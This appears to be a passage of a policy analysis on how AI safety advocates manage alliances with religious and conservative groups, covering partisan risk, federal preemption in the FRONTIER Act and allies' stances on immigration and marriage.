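Rethink Priorities found only a small gap between Democrats and Republicans on AI risk, and safety advocates have a lot to lose if it grows. Humans First's chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party movement, and Bannon is one of the most divisive people in American politics. Signing letters with them may get a safety group a hearing from Republicans, but from January Democrats will run the committees that write AI bills. The Future of Life Institute has reduced this danger by courting unions and progressives as well. The faith leaders' letters carried little partisan risk because the signers included liberal rabbis and conservative lawyers.

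Allies may also want different things after they have won together. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act restricted what states could demand of AI developers but let states keep protecting minors. A church that cares mainly about children could have accepted that bargain. Safety advocates would have lost the state rules that matter most to them and had to rely on the federal ones. One safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about advanced AI. The account IFA published in late 2025 included a similar worry, that House leaders might be offering child-safety bills to make preemption easier to pass.

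Safety advocates could also leave the alliance. If Congress offered strict licensing of the most powerful models in return for overriding every state AI law, someone who thinks those models might kill everyone would probably accept, since a dangerous model in Texas threatens people in Vermont. Many of the faith leaders, who told Congress that local people often know their own needs best, would refuse. Fiefia has suggested a way to keep both groups together: the federal government would handle catastrophic risks, and the states would handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

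Religious organisations also campaign for many other causes. The National Association of Evangelicals has asked the administration to reconsider its low cap on refugees and has spoken up for immigrants. In October 2026 its president and the chairman of the Catholic bishops' migration committee asked Congress to open legal pathways for long-settled immigrants, according to Christian Daily International's *Evangelical, Catholic leaders urge US Congress to widen legal immigration paths*. These positions could irritate the same Republicans whom safety advocates hope Kim will persuade. Liberty Counsel, which is best known for fighting same-sex marriage, would cause trouble on the other side of politics.

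Safety groups can avoid most of this by agreeing with allies on one bill at a time, as the signers of the November letter did. They would be foolish to take a position on refugees or marriage in return for a signature. Refusing is harder when the favour is for a partner who has spent two years helping with AI bills, and churches may stop working with a group that always says no.
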